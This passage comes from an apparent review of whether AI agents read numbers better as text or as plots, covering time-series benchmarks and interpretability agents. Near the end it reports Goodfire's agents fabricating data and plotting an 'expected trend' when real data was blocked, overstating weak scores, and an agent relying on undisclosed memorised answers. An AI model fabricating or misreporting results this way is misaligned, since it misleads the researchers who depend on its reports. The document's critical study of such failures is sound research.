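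*TokenSwap* (2026) found that replacing one word or phrase in a question with a picture lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, and replacing more lowered it by about 20. Adding blank white pictures to the full text changed accuracy by no more than one point, so the longer input does not explain the drop. The gap was smaller in models that reason before answering, which is another reason to expect a smaller gap in an agent with thinking switched on. Fu and colleagues had noticed that answers to images were shorter and sometimes skipped the reasoning, even though the prompt had asked for it.

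None of this explains the breakpoint problems, where the answer can almost be read from the formula. Many IsoBench problems began as a formula or matrix that software then drew, so a model given the image has to decode it to recover the original text.

### Circuit graphs, patching tables and photographs

Some interpretability results have the same structure as these problems. A *circuit* is a set of model components, such as attention heads, and the connections through which they produce some behaviour. Researchers often draw it as a graph with a weight on each connection, much like the network of pipes. An agent may have to find out whether one head can influence another, or which connection carries the most weight. The IsoBench results suggest that text is better here, and agents that study circuits mostly work from text. A list of connections is probably better than a matrix, because a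 circuit with 50 components and 120 connections takes 120 lines as a list but 2,500 entries, nearly all of them zero, as a matrix. An agent with a code tool can also compute a path or a maximum flow exactly instead of reading it off either form.

*Activation patching* replaces an internal activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run and measures how much the output changes. The result is often a table with a row for each layer and a column for each attention head. The agent only has to look up numbers to find the head with the largest effect or to check whether a given head's effect exceeds 0.2, so text is again the natural choice. When the agent needs to see how the effect rises and falls across the layers, the table is more like a time series, and models have often done better with time series when shown a plot.

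An attribution map over a photograph is a different case, because no text is isomorphic to the photograph. The closest cases in IsoBench are its science questions, for which one of the researchers described each figure by hand. The researchers had first tried descriptions by GPT-4, but these often added reasoning and outside knowledge, which inflated the scores.

Software can help match the scores to the photograph before the agent sees anything. A segmentation model can outline the dog, the ball and the lawn, and a few lines of code can add up the scores inside each outline. The agent then gets a short table listing each object's name and total score, so comparing the dog with the ball is as exact as an IsoBench problem. The agent still needs the photograph to check that the outlines are right and that no important object is missing.

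## Time series and the advantage of plots for overall shape

Long time series, such as training curves, are the main case in which models have done better with a picture than with text. A training curve may have thousands of values, and an agent checking only whether the loss has levelled off could misread dozens of them and still get the right answer. By contrast, misreading one of the 25 numbers in an IsoBench network can change the answer.

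### Eight tasks, with numbers or with a plot

Daswani, Bellaiche and colleagues (2024), in *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models*, gave four models the same data either as lists of numbers or as plots. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and their smaller versions, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Five of the tasks used artificial data:

- Name a function (linear, quadratic, cubic, exponential or periodic) from 50 to 2,500 noisy points.
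- Decide whether two noisy lines are positively or negatively correlated.
- Count the clusters in a scatter of points, from one to nine.
- Pick a function's derivative from four candidates.
- Pick a quadratic function's derivative from four straight lines, which takes the size of the slope as well as its direction.

The other three tasks used real data. In fall detection, the model classifies 15 seconds of readings from a motion sensor's six signals as a fall, a near fall or an ordinary activity. Activity recognition uses similar readings to distinguish sitting, standing, walking, cycling and climbing stairs. In the readiness task, the model uses about a month of daily training loads to classify the trend as up or down.

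To find a good text format, the researchers tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 digits of precision, commas and spaces as separators, and a rescaling method from earlier work on forecasting. Shorter numbers did slightly better overall, the separator hardly mattered, and rescaling mostly hurt. The text format still put the model at a disadvantage because the prompts list all the x values and then all the y values, so the model has to match the 700th number in one list with the 700th in the other. The x values also take up half the tokens, though they add almost no information when the points are evenly spaced.

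The table shows the median gain from using a plot, in percentage points of accuracy for the artificial tasks and of F1 for the real ones. "Shots" are labelled examples in the prompt.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the function | +32 | +22 | +46 | +4 |
| Correlation of two lines | +33 | +25 | +17 | +33 |
| Derivative | +16 | +8 | 0 | −2 |
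| Quadratic derivative | +27 | +15 | −17 | +17 |
| Quadratic derivative, 3 shots | +17 | +32 | +10 | +28 |
| Falls, 1 shot | +3 | +11 | +32 | +13 |
| Falls, 10 shots | +21 | +17 | +50 | +40 |
| Activity, 1 shot | +9 | +12 | +3 | +20 |
| Activity, 5 shots | +11 | +23 | +18 | +23 |
| Readiness | not tested | −8 | not tested | +7 |

In the cluster task, plots reduced the average error by 1.0 to 2.3 clusters. Plots failed to help in only four comparisons: the derivative task for the two larger models, the quadratic derivative for GPT-4o without examples, and readiness for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The derivative tasks require several steps of reasoning, and the quadratic one also depends on magnitudes. The readiness task has only about 30 numbers, and Daswani and colleagues had not expected plots to help much there.

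Plots improved fall detection enough to matter in practice. With ten shots, GPT-4o reached 92% sensitivity and 81% specificity using plots, compared with 70% and 49% using numbers. A conventional classifier trained for the task reached 96% on both.

Two of the other gains are less reliable than they look. In the cluster task, only the text prompt told the model that a rough estimate was fine and that no explanation was needed. In the quadratic task with examples, the published text prompt repeats each example's x values where the y values should be. If the researchers ran it as printed, every text example was wrong, which could explain why GPT-4o lost its advantage with text once it got examples. The text and image prompts for naming functions and judging correlation match closely, so those results are more trustworthy.

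### The effect of length and noise

Gemini 1.5 Pro's median gain of 4 points on naming functions hides a strong effect of length. In separate runs on the same task, where guessing scores 20%, its accuracy was:

| Number of points | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 62% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| Plot | 67% | 70% | 68% | 74% |

With 50 points, the two forms are within the margin of error. With 2,500, the plot doubles the score.

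Noise works the other way. Without noise, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95% with plots and 73% with numbers, but at the highest noise level it scored 40% with both. The researchers added the noise $\varepsilon$ inside the function, so the periodic series is $\sin(x + \varepsilon)$, and its average at any $x$ is

$$e^{-\sigma^2/2}\,\sin x$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level. At $\sigma = 2$, the average wave has 14% of its original height, and at $\sigma = 5$ it has practically none. A plot can't show a shape that the noise has erased.

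This partly explains the one type of function on which text did better. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognized 87% of periodic functions from numbers and only 45% from plots, but the 87% probably overstates the model's ability. As the precision rose from 2 to 16 digits, accuracy on periodic functions rose from 55% to 96%, while accuracy on exponential, linear and quadratic functions fell by 18 to 21 points. Extra decimals don't help identify a wave, so it is more likely that the model called more series periodic when the numbers looked disorderly.

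Accuracy was nearly the same at 25 dots per inch, where the default figure is 160 pixels wide, as at 400 dots per inch. Colours, markers and plotting styles also made little difference. If the question is only about overall shape, a tool builder can save tokens by using a small picture.

### What each form costs

Under Google's rules at the time, a plot of up to 384 pixels on each side used 258 tokens and a larger one used 1,290, however many values it showed. In the most expensive experiment, five-shot activity recognition on GPT-4o, each question took nearly 128,000 tokens ($0.32) as text or 50 images ($0.032) as plots. With ten shots, the text no longer fitted into GPT-4o's context, even though the researchers had averaged neighbouring readings to shorten it.

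The tenfold reduction in tokens depends on the model. At the default setting for Gemini 3 and 4, the same 50 plots would use 56,000 tokens, just under half as many as the text.

Other measurements show a gap of roughly the same size. *KairosVL* (2026) reports that text takes 5 to 8 tokens per value with GPT-4o, or 5,000 to 8,000 tokens for 1,000 values. In *Twice Upon a Time*, Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues (2026) built a time-series model on Qwen3-VL-8B that uses 230 tokens for each line plot.

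### Where the trend is

Daswani and colleagues suggest that tokenizers handle long lists of decimals poorly and that vision encoders capture patterns over time better, but they did not investigate the mechanism.

Suppose a researcher records the classifier's score for the golden retriever's photograph after each of 1,000 training steps, and the score follows

$$y_i = 0.20 + 0.0006\,i + \varepsilon_i$$

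where $\varepsilon_i$ is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The score rises from about 0.20 to 0.80, but neighbouring values say almost nothing about the rise. The later of two neighbours is higher in 50.2% of cases. For two values 500 steps apart, the figure is 98%, but at four tokens per value they are 2,000 tokens apart in the text. To find the trend, the model has to combine many distant numbers, each of which is unreliable by itself.

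In a 448×448-pixel plot with an axis from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.6 covers 269 pixels, or almost ten 28-pixel image tokens. The vision encoder has already linked these tokens to one another. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) attributes the same advantage to line plots, which turn trends and extremes into explicit geometry.

The plot is much worse for small differences. A change of 0.001 moves the line by less than half a pixel, and each column of tokens covers about 62 training steps. An agent can't use this plot to tell whether the score was higher at step 700 than at step 701. With numbered rows of text, the agent can look up the two values.

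### Anomalies

Detecting anomalies is a good test of this account, because an anomaly can be a single odd value or a change in the whole pattern. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and two families of open models on series of 400 values, and on sets of 20 series with 200 values each. These are the average F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

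| Anomaly | Numbers | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Single points | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Stretches of 20 points | 13.7 | 27.5 |
| One whole series out of 20 | 3.7 | 51.2 |

The order is as expected, but for single points both scores are close to useless. Isolation Forest, a conventional algorithm, scored 62.1.

The plot's score for single points may depend more on whether the model locates the anomaly precisely than on whether it sees it. Polak and Morgan measured an average horizontal error on published plots that would equal 11 steps on a 400-step axis. If the score gives no credit for near misses, a model could see every spike and still score near zero.

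Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, used a version of F1 that gives credit for near misses. By this measure, images also beat text for single-point anomalies. The only exception was changes in frequency, where GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better with text. Zhou and Yu recommend running a Fourier analysis before the model sees such data, which an agent with a code tool can do in a line or two of code.

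The length of the text explains part of the gap between text and images, but probably not all of it. In the same work, shortening the text from 1,000 values to 300 consistently improved the results, even though it discarded information. But most of the best text prompts already used the shortened series, and images still gave better results.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, long series caused a cruder failure, in which a model ignores the data and writes something like 0, 1, 2, 3 until it reaches its token limit. GPT-4o-mini gave ungrounded answers to all 100 samples when given text, to 57 when given both text and images, and to none when given only images. Adding the numbers to a plot of a long series can therefore make answers worse, at least with small models from 2024.

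### Newer models, reasoning and code

Most of these models are several generations old, but the slightly newer results still favour plots. In *KairosVL*, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4V-Plus each did better with images than with text in each of three real-world scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest gap (72.6% with text and 79.4% with images), and GPT-4o had one of the largest (17.8% and 77.3%).

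GPT-5 answered the 4,125 multiple-choice questions of *TSRBench* (2026) with a plot alone and with a plot and numbers. According to Zisling and colleagues, adding the numbers raised overall accuracy from 52.4% to 55.6%. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 72.0% on numerical reasoning, but only from 83.6% to 84.9% on pattern recognition. This fits the idea that plots convey shape and numbers convey exact values, but without a text-only score, the results don't show that the plot was better than the numbers.

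Reasoning may narrow the gap between plots and text. Zhou and Yu found that prompting models to reason step by step made them worse at detecting anomalies, but their models had no training in extended reasoning. On one part of *MMTS-BENCH* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.56 from text with minimal reasoning effort and 0.72 with high effort. A current agent that uses extended reasoning may therefore do much better with numbers as text than GPT-4o did.

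*CaTS-Bench* (2025) reports the main contrary finding. When VLMs wrote captions for time series, removing the plot changed the captions little. Printing the values on the plot had a much larger effect, especially on the minimum, maximum and mean. The models' attention fell mostly on titles and axis labels and hardly on the line. Attention maps are weak evidence, and writing a caption full of statistics depends more on reading numbers than on recognizing a shape. Still, the result suggests that a model given a plot may describe what such series usually look like instead of what the plot shows.

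Even when a model uses the line, the axis scale can affect its answer. Zisling and colleagues trained a version of their model on line plots alone and then rescaled the data for questions whose answers don't depend on scale. Dividing every value by ten raised accuracy from 52.7% to 58.2%, and shifting the values upward lowered it to 48.9%.

Adding a second picture, which leaves out the scale, to the line plot improved results. The second picture places overlapping windows of the series side by side, so that a repeating pattern appears as stripes. Overall accuracy on *TSRBench* rose from 45.2% to 53.2%, while using the line plot twice gave 44.8%. Much of the gain came from one task, event prediction, where accuracy rose from 21.7% to 84.2%. The model needed training to read the second picture, so an agent built on a commercial model may not benefit.

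None of these experiments compares plots with numbers for a model that can run code. *TS-Skill* (2026) gives its VLMs both plots and numbers so that they don't have to read every value off the image. An agent system built by Xu and colleagues comes closest to testing this. It first classifies the type of anomaly in a series, then runs Isolation Forest for single points or shows Gemini a plot for longer stretches. It scored 65.4 on points, slightly above Isolation Forest alone, and 38.6 on stretches, compared with 32.9 for Gemini with a simple prompt.

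Code would make many of the original tasks trivial. An agent can fit all five function types and compare the errors, or compute a correlation exactly.

### Shape or value, short or long

IsoBench found a clear advantage for text, and most time-series studies find one for plots. The two mostly tested different kinds of problem, and the results fit together once they are sorted by the length of the input and by what the question asks:

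| | Question about values | Question about shape |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 50 numbers | Text is better (maximum flow) | Little difference (functions with 50 points, training loads) |
| Hundreds or thousands of numbers | Both are poor, so use code (single odd points) | Plots are better (functions with 2,500 points, odd stretches) |

Plots tend to work better for tasks that depend on shape, and text for tasks that depend on values, but there are exceptions. IsoBench's breakpoint problems depend on shape, but models did much better with text because the text was a formula rather than a list of sampled points. The quadratic derivative task depends on values, but only GPT-4o did better with numbers than with plots.

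### Traces and curves in interpretability

None of these studies used interpretability data, but several common interpretability results have the same form as a time series. These results fall into different parts of the table.

A training curve is long and noisy, and the usual questions are whether it has levelled off or where it suddenly dropped. A plot is the natural choice for answering them, but it can hide small changes. If a loss falls from 10 to 2, a later bump of 0.02 is about one pixel high in a plot 448 pixels high. A tool can let the agent pick a range of steps from the full plot and then return that range as numbers or as a new plot. Models can read this shorter series well in either form.

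Layer-by-layer curves are usually short. For example, patching each layer of a 32-layer model gives only 32 values. At that length, a plot shows the overall shape little or no better than the numbers do, and the numbers are better for comparing two layers. Written as text, the values take about 130 tokens, fewer than a typical plot.

For an activation trace, which gives a feature's activation on each token of a text, the choice between a plot and text depends on how often the feature is active. An SAE feature might respond to 12 tokens out of 1,000. A list of those 12 tokens with their positions and activations is complete, takes fewer input tokens than a plot, and shows the agent the words. If a neuron is at least slightly active on every token, the trace is dense, and a plot is better for noticing patterns such as activation that climbs through each paragraph.

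We can only infer whether a two-dimensional attribution map behaves like a long series. The retriever's map has 576 values, about as many as the series on which Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54% with numbers and 70% with a plot. Where the hot regions lie is also a question about shape, and writing the map as text separates vertical neighbours. But a line plot shows values as height, while a heatmap shows them as colour, and the open models in the thermal-image tests gave little sign of using colour. A heatmap may therefore help an agent see where the hot regions are but give it a poor idea of how hot they are.

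## Agents that study language models through text results and notebooks

When the subject model is a language model, its input is a sentence, so a result can give a score for each word. An agent can read "Joseph: 0.81" without matching a colour to a scale or a patch to an object. Most builders of such agents give them tools that return text. Others let the agent write code in a notebook, where it can also draw a figure and look at it.

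### Attention scores as a short list

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that explains circuits in language models. Three of them also co-wrote the MAIA paper. The agent receives 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and has to describe what each component does. Most of the components are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one.

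In the best-known of these tasks, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent has four tools, and all of them return text:

- The first lists a prompt's tokens with their positions.
- The second gives the attention weights from one chosen token to the tokens before it.
- The third is the *logit lens*, which translates a component's output into probabilities for the next token. By default it returns the 20 most likely tokens.
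- The fourth runs activation patching and returns the change in probability for chosen tokens, or for the top ten.

The agent's published run on head 9 in layer 9 started from results like these, measured from the final "to":

| Person giving | Name with the highest attention | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gregory | Joseph | 0.81 |
| Kenneth | Ryan | 0.87 |
| Joshua | Stephanie | 0.87 |

The head attends to the person who isn't giving, and the logit lens often gave that name a probability above 0.9. From this the agent drew up five hypotheses, including that the head might attend to recipients, to whoever isn't acting, or to the first name in the sentence. To distinguish between them, the agent wrote new prompts: some in which Sarah "talked to" someone instead of giving, some with the names in the opposite order, and some with three people.

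The agent concluded that the head finds the human recipient of an action and promotes that name. Patching the head lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16, and the head did not respond the same way to companies. The researchers who discovered the circuit had called this head a "name mover", which is close to the agent's answer. The agent also claimed that the specialization "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

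Text works well here because the tools have already filtered out most of the data. The agent sees only 20 of the about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and only the row it asked for from the 14-row attention map for the sentence about Mary and John. The agent can also change a word in the prompt without relying on an image generator to draw the change correctly. However, it learns nothing about positions it doesn't ask about.

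### How much of the answer comes from the results

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's descriptions with published ones for six circuits, using GPT-5 to match them. Over three runs of each task, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 per component. It often agreed with the human experts but not consistently. A one-shot version, in which Claude Opus 4.1 answered from a fixed set of results for ten prompts, did about as well.

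This result differs from MAIA's dog-breed task, where GPT-4V did far worse without experiments. The difference is probably because the one-shot version here already had fixed results from patching experiments, while GPT-4V had only exemplars.

The agent may have scored well because it already knew the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude directly about the circuit in the Mary and John task, it listed the heads and their roles from memory, including the name mover in the table above. The agent never mentioned this knowledge while working on the task.

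To find out whether the agent used the numbers at all, the researchers mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{original} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled}$$

Accuracy hardly changed until $\alpha$ passed 0.7, then fell substantially, which shows that the agent relied on the results. The earlier flat stretch could reflect memory, but the agent could also have been reading the partly shuffled results. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.6 and shuffling moves Joseph's 0.81 to the word "store". "Store" then gets about 0.49 and Joseph about 0.32. The wrong word in first place changes from prompt to prompt while the recipient's name stays second, so a careful reader of ten such lists could still find the pattern.

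Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that doesn't depend on published answers. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change. Swapping two heads that the agent put in the same group should make little difference. On the Mary and John circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28, with higher scores being better. Researchers could use the same score to compare text with images for this kind of agent, since a memorized description wouldn't by itself make two heads interchangeable.

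### Narrow tools instead of a notebook

In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne explain why they decided against a notebook. They wanted to improve on Delphi, a standard pipeline that shows a language model the texts on which an SAE feature is most active and asks it to describe the feature. They had checked 50 of Delphi's descriptions by hand and found problems with 19. Some were too broad or too narrow, and others described the feature's input when the feature was about the next word.

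Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, has separate tools for sampling texts at different activation levels, testing sentences it expects to activate or not activate the feature, and steering the subject model, Gemma 2 2B. They considered giving it a Jupyter notebook with full access to the SAE. They decided against it because they expected it to be slower, more expensive and harder to debug, and addressing the failures they had found required a few specific kinds of evidence. With the narrow tools, the agent already costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, and its transcripts are easy to read.

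On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%. Human experts with a similar set of tools averaged 67.6%. (The post's summary compares the agent's and Delphi's averages with 58% for the experts, but that is the experts' score on only one of three measures.) The scores measure how well a language model can predict the feature's activations from the description, and more careful descriptions seem to score lower. For one feature, Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and got 97.5% on detection, while the experts' description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", got 59%.

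So the tie with Delphi is little evidence of whether a notebook would have done better. A text tool can also hide how noisy a feature is. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that more than 98% of a feature's activations lie below the top range, and that these look much noisier than the strongest examples. An agent that sees only a list of the strongest will find a clean pattern whether or not one exists, so they returned samples from the whole range. A histogram could have shown the spread of activations in one small image, but not the text that produced them.

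Text also accumulates over a run, to between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and the agent lost track of its early findings. In one run, it rephrased a description 45 times trying to gain 2%, without running any more experiments. The agent consistently did better when it could save notes and reread them before its final answer.

### InterpAgent's unread figures

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, which falls between these designs. Its agents run Python in a shared session, but they mostly execute prepared code and are told not to modify it. One agent searches for features that separate groups of prompts, such as Spanish prompts from those in other languages. A second agent writes and tests descriptions of the features the first one finds.

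The first agent's software saves tables as CSV files, which the second agent loads. It also saves figures as PDFs for people to view, and the published prompts don't tell either agent to open them. The agents lose little by not seeing the figures, because the software has already tested each feature for a difference between groups and ranked the features by the size of that difference. A heatmap of features against prompt categories, with bright blocks along the diagonal, mainly lets a person see that the ranking makes sense.

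In one test on a small model trained on Python code, the method recovered two of four neurons that other researchers had taken about a day to identify by hand.

The evidence that InterpAgent improves descriptions is weaker than it looks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando started with a one-shot description of each feature, had the agent revise it up to four times and ranked all the versions on seven measures. A revised version came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o-mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if four revisions and the original were all equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. By that standard, the results for Gemini and Claude are close to chance, and GPT-4o-mini's revisions are worse than its first attempts.

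Working from text is cheap. Describing one feature with GPT-4o-mini took 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens, and cost $0.006. The projected cost with GPT-5.4 is $0.12, but the same projection gives only a third of GPT-4o-mini's measured cost, so the actual cost with GPT-5.4 is probably closer to $0.40.

### Notebooks that return images

*You and Your Research Agent*, an October 2025 blog post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an agent called Scribe that works in a live Jupyter notebook session. Scribe sends code to the session, which runs it and returns the output as text, an error message or an image. Variables stay in memory between calls, so Scribe loads a large model once and can fix a mistake without starting again.

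Goodfire argues that agents need tools that use a model's visual abilities, because many experiments involve figures, plots and images.

In the first, Scribe got an SAE for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, along with the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and had to find interesting features. It found feature 2812, which is active on stretches of DNA that code for ribosomal RNA, and presented the result in a figure. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported this feature in the Evo 2 preprint. The example shows that an agent can produce a useful figure, but it doesn't show that the agent needed to see it, since code can compare a feature's active positions with the annotated RNA regions and return the overlap as one number. As with the name mover, the agent could also have recalled the result if its model had seen the preprint in training.

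In the second example, Scribe had to make Flux, an image generator, draw smiling faces by changing Flux's activations. It took the difference between the activations for smiling and frowning faces, then used it to steer Flux as it generated new images. This procedure doesn't produce a number that measures whether the new face smiles. A separate classifier could score the smile, but it might miss that the face also looks older or has lost an ear, which anyone looking at the picture would notice.

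Both examples come from Goodfire, which didn't compare Scribe with a version that received only text. Its account of what goes wrong is more informative because it concerns how far to trust a figure. Goodfire's researchers have seen agents invent data when a bug or a blocked download kept them from getting real data. In the company's illustration, the agent says it will plot the expected trend. Such a figure looks exactly like a successful result, so a VLM that reads it perfectly will confirm the trend. A reader can find out that the data was invented only by checking the code or the data behind the plot.

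Agents also described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" and accepted 100% accuracy that came from a bug. Goodfire's remedy is a second model that reviews the work, either during or afterwards. A notebook helps the reviewer because it keeps the code, numbers and figures in one file. Agents that run separate scripts tend to leave many disorganized image files, and it can be hard to tell which script produced each one.

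Seer, a library for running interpretability agents, supports both notebooks and narrow text tools. It starts a sandbox with the subject model already loaded, and the agent works there through a Python session. In notebook mode the agent has full access to Jupyter, while in local mode it can use only the functions the researcher exposes. Seer is also intended for comparing different tools on the same investigation, so it would be convenient for testing narrow text tools against a notebook.

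### From a figure to a number

A notebook also allows a third way of working, in which the array stays in the session's memory and never enters the agent's context. The agent plots the array, looks for a pattern, and then writes code that measures the pattern on the full data.

*Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) describes an astronomy system in which a VLM examines plots. In one case, the system had to test whether a line in a spectrum was shaped like a single bell curve. It fitted the curve and plotted the result. The VLM noticed a dip in the middle of the line and a W-shaped pattern in the difference between the data and the fitted curve. It suggested that the dip could be caused by either two sources or one source with absorption in front of it.

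A second agent, which never sees images, proposed five models of the line. The system fitted them all and compared them by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. The absorption model scored best, beating a more complicated model by 17 and the single curve by more than 6,000. Gandhi and colleagues had generated the data from the absorption model. The two best models both reproduced the dip, so the system could hardly have chosen between them from the plot alone, but the plot gave it a reason to try absorption.

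An agent can treat an attention pattern the same way. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, earlier researchers had labelled head 6 in layer 2 a *previous-token head*, meaning that each token attends mainly to the one before it. Haklay's agent didn't consistently recognize this pattern.

Suppose the agent runs a 40-token text through the model and stores the attention weights in an array $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight from token $i$ to token $j$. The array has 1,600 cells, so Python would abbreviate it when printing. The agent first removes the weights on the start-of-text token, because many heads put excess attention there and those weights would make the others hard to see. It then rescales the remaining weights so that each row sums to 1 and draws a heatmap.

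If the label is right, the heatmap should show a bright stripe just below the diagonal. A stripe exactly on the diagonal would mean that each token attends to itself. In a 448-pixel picture, the two stripes are 11 pixels apart, less than half the width of a 28-pixel image token, and a VLM could easily confuse them. So the agent should take only the stripe from the picture and leave its exact place to code:

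$$s_d = \frac{1}{n-d}\sum_{i=d+1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_j A_{ij} = i-d\Big]$$

This is the share of tokens whose highest weight falls $d$ places back. A true previous-token head has $s_1$ close to 1, and a head that attends to the current token has $s_0$ close to 1.

One text isn't enough to test an idea, since it may be the text that suggested the idea. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts from the Pile, a large text collection, and found that the previous token got the highest weight in only 42% of cases. For a 40-token text, choosing at random among the available tokens would give about 8%. The previous token therefore gets the highest weight far more often than chance, but in most cases another token does. A single heatmap could have made the old label look either correct or baseless, depending on the text chosen.

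The agent should look at the other 58% next. It can draw the texts with the lowest $s_1$, or list the tokens that received the highest weight instead. The list is probably better here because it includes the words. If most of the tokens are commas, the agent has a new hypothesis, which it should test on texts it hasn't used yet. It should also choose the measure before seeing the result, given how readily Scribe's models called a poor score a signal. The weights only show where the head attends, so the agent still needs patching to find out whether the model's answer depends on that attention.

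Some plotting tools let an agent get values without estimating them. With the framework in *Beyond Pixels* (2026), an agent can read the data behind its own interactive plot, or interact with the plot to focus on one part. The two abilities complemented each other in tests, but every question had only two possible answers.

### Whether agents gain from seeing their own plots

Gandhi and colleagues tested their system on ten tasks like the one with the spectral line. With a VLM looking at the plots, it solved 70% to 80% on the first attempt. Versions that worked with code and text solved 40% to 50%, and versions with code alone solved 20% to 30%. The gap between images and text is two to four tasks, which could be luck. The researchers also wrote the tasks themselves, and each one involves a model that fits poorly and a better one to be found. A plot of the errors is especially revealing in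 such cases.

In a larger experiment, which appeared in October 2026, Wang, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 questions about business data. *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* compares three conditions in which the agent could write and run code. In the first, the agent saw only printed output and couldn't draw charts. In the second, it saw only the charts it had drawn, plus error messages. In the third, it could use both printed output and charts. Scores collapsed in a control condition without tools.

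The agents with charts alone scored slightly higher than those with text alone. Much as in the time-series studies, charts were better for changes over time, patterns and anomalies, while text was better for looking up a number or checking a condition. The close overall scores are less surprising given that an agent that draws its own chart can print the exact values on it. Nothing in the described setup prevents it from writing numbers into an error message, too. The result therefore shows that an agent can work using images, but not how much it learned from the shapes in them.

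With both forms available, the four models differed widely in how often they drew:

| Model | Score | Tasks with text only | Tasks with text and charts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.2 | 102 | 98 | 18,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.2 | 198 | 2 | 6,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6 | 198 | 2 | 6,400 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.2 | 143 | 57 | 30,100 |

The two models that drew more also scored higher, but they used about three to five times as many tokens, and four models are too few to separate the effect of charts from other differences between the models. It is more telling that having both forms didn't reliably raise scores to the level of charts alone on the questions about patterns. The agents could read charts and were allowed to draw them, but they often didn't draw them when it would have helped.

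Wang and colleagues tried to change this habit with written advice. They had agents solve the same tasks several times, sometimes with text and sometimes with charts, and had another model turn the comparisons into short documents about what to compute and when to draw charts. Agents that could consult these documents were more accurate on a separate report-writing benchmark, by 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 5, 2.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.6 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of the advice concerned the analysis rather than the charts, so the gains can't be attributed to the charts alone.

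These questions were about company data, and nobody has run the same comparison on attention maps or SAE features. But the behavior probably carries over, because it comes from the models rather than the data. A researcher who gives an agent a notebook and expects it to inspect the heatmaps should say so in the prompt or have the tool return the images automatically.
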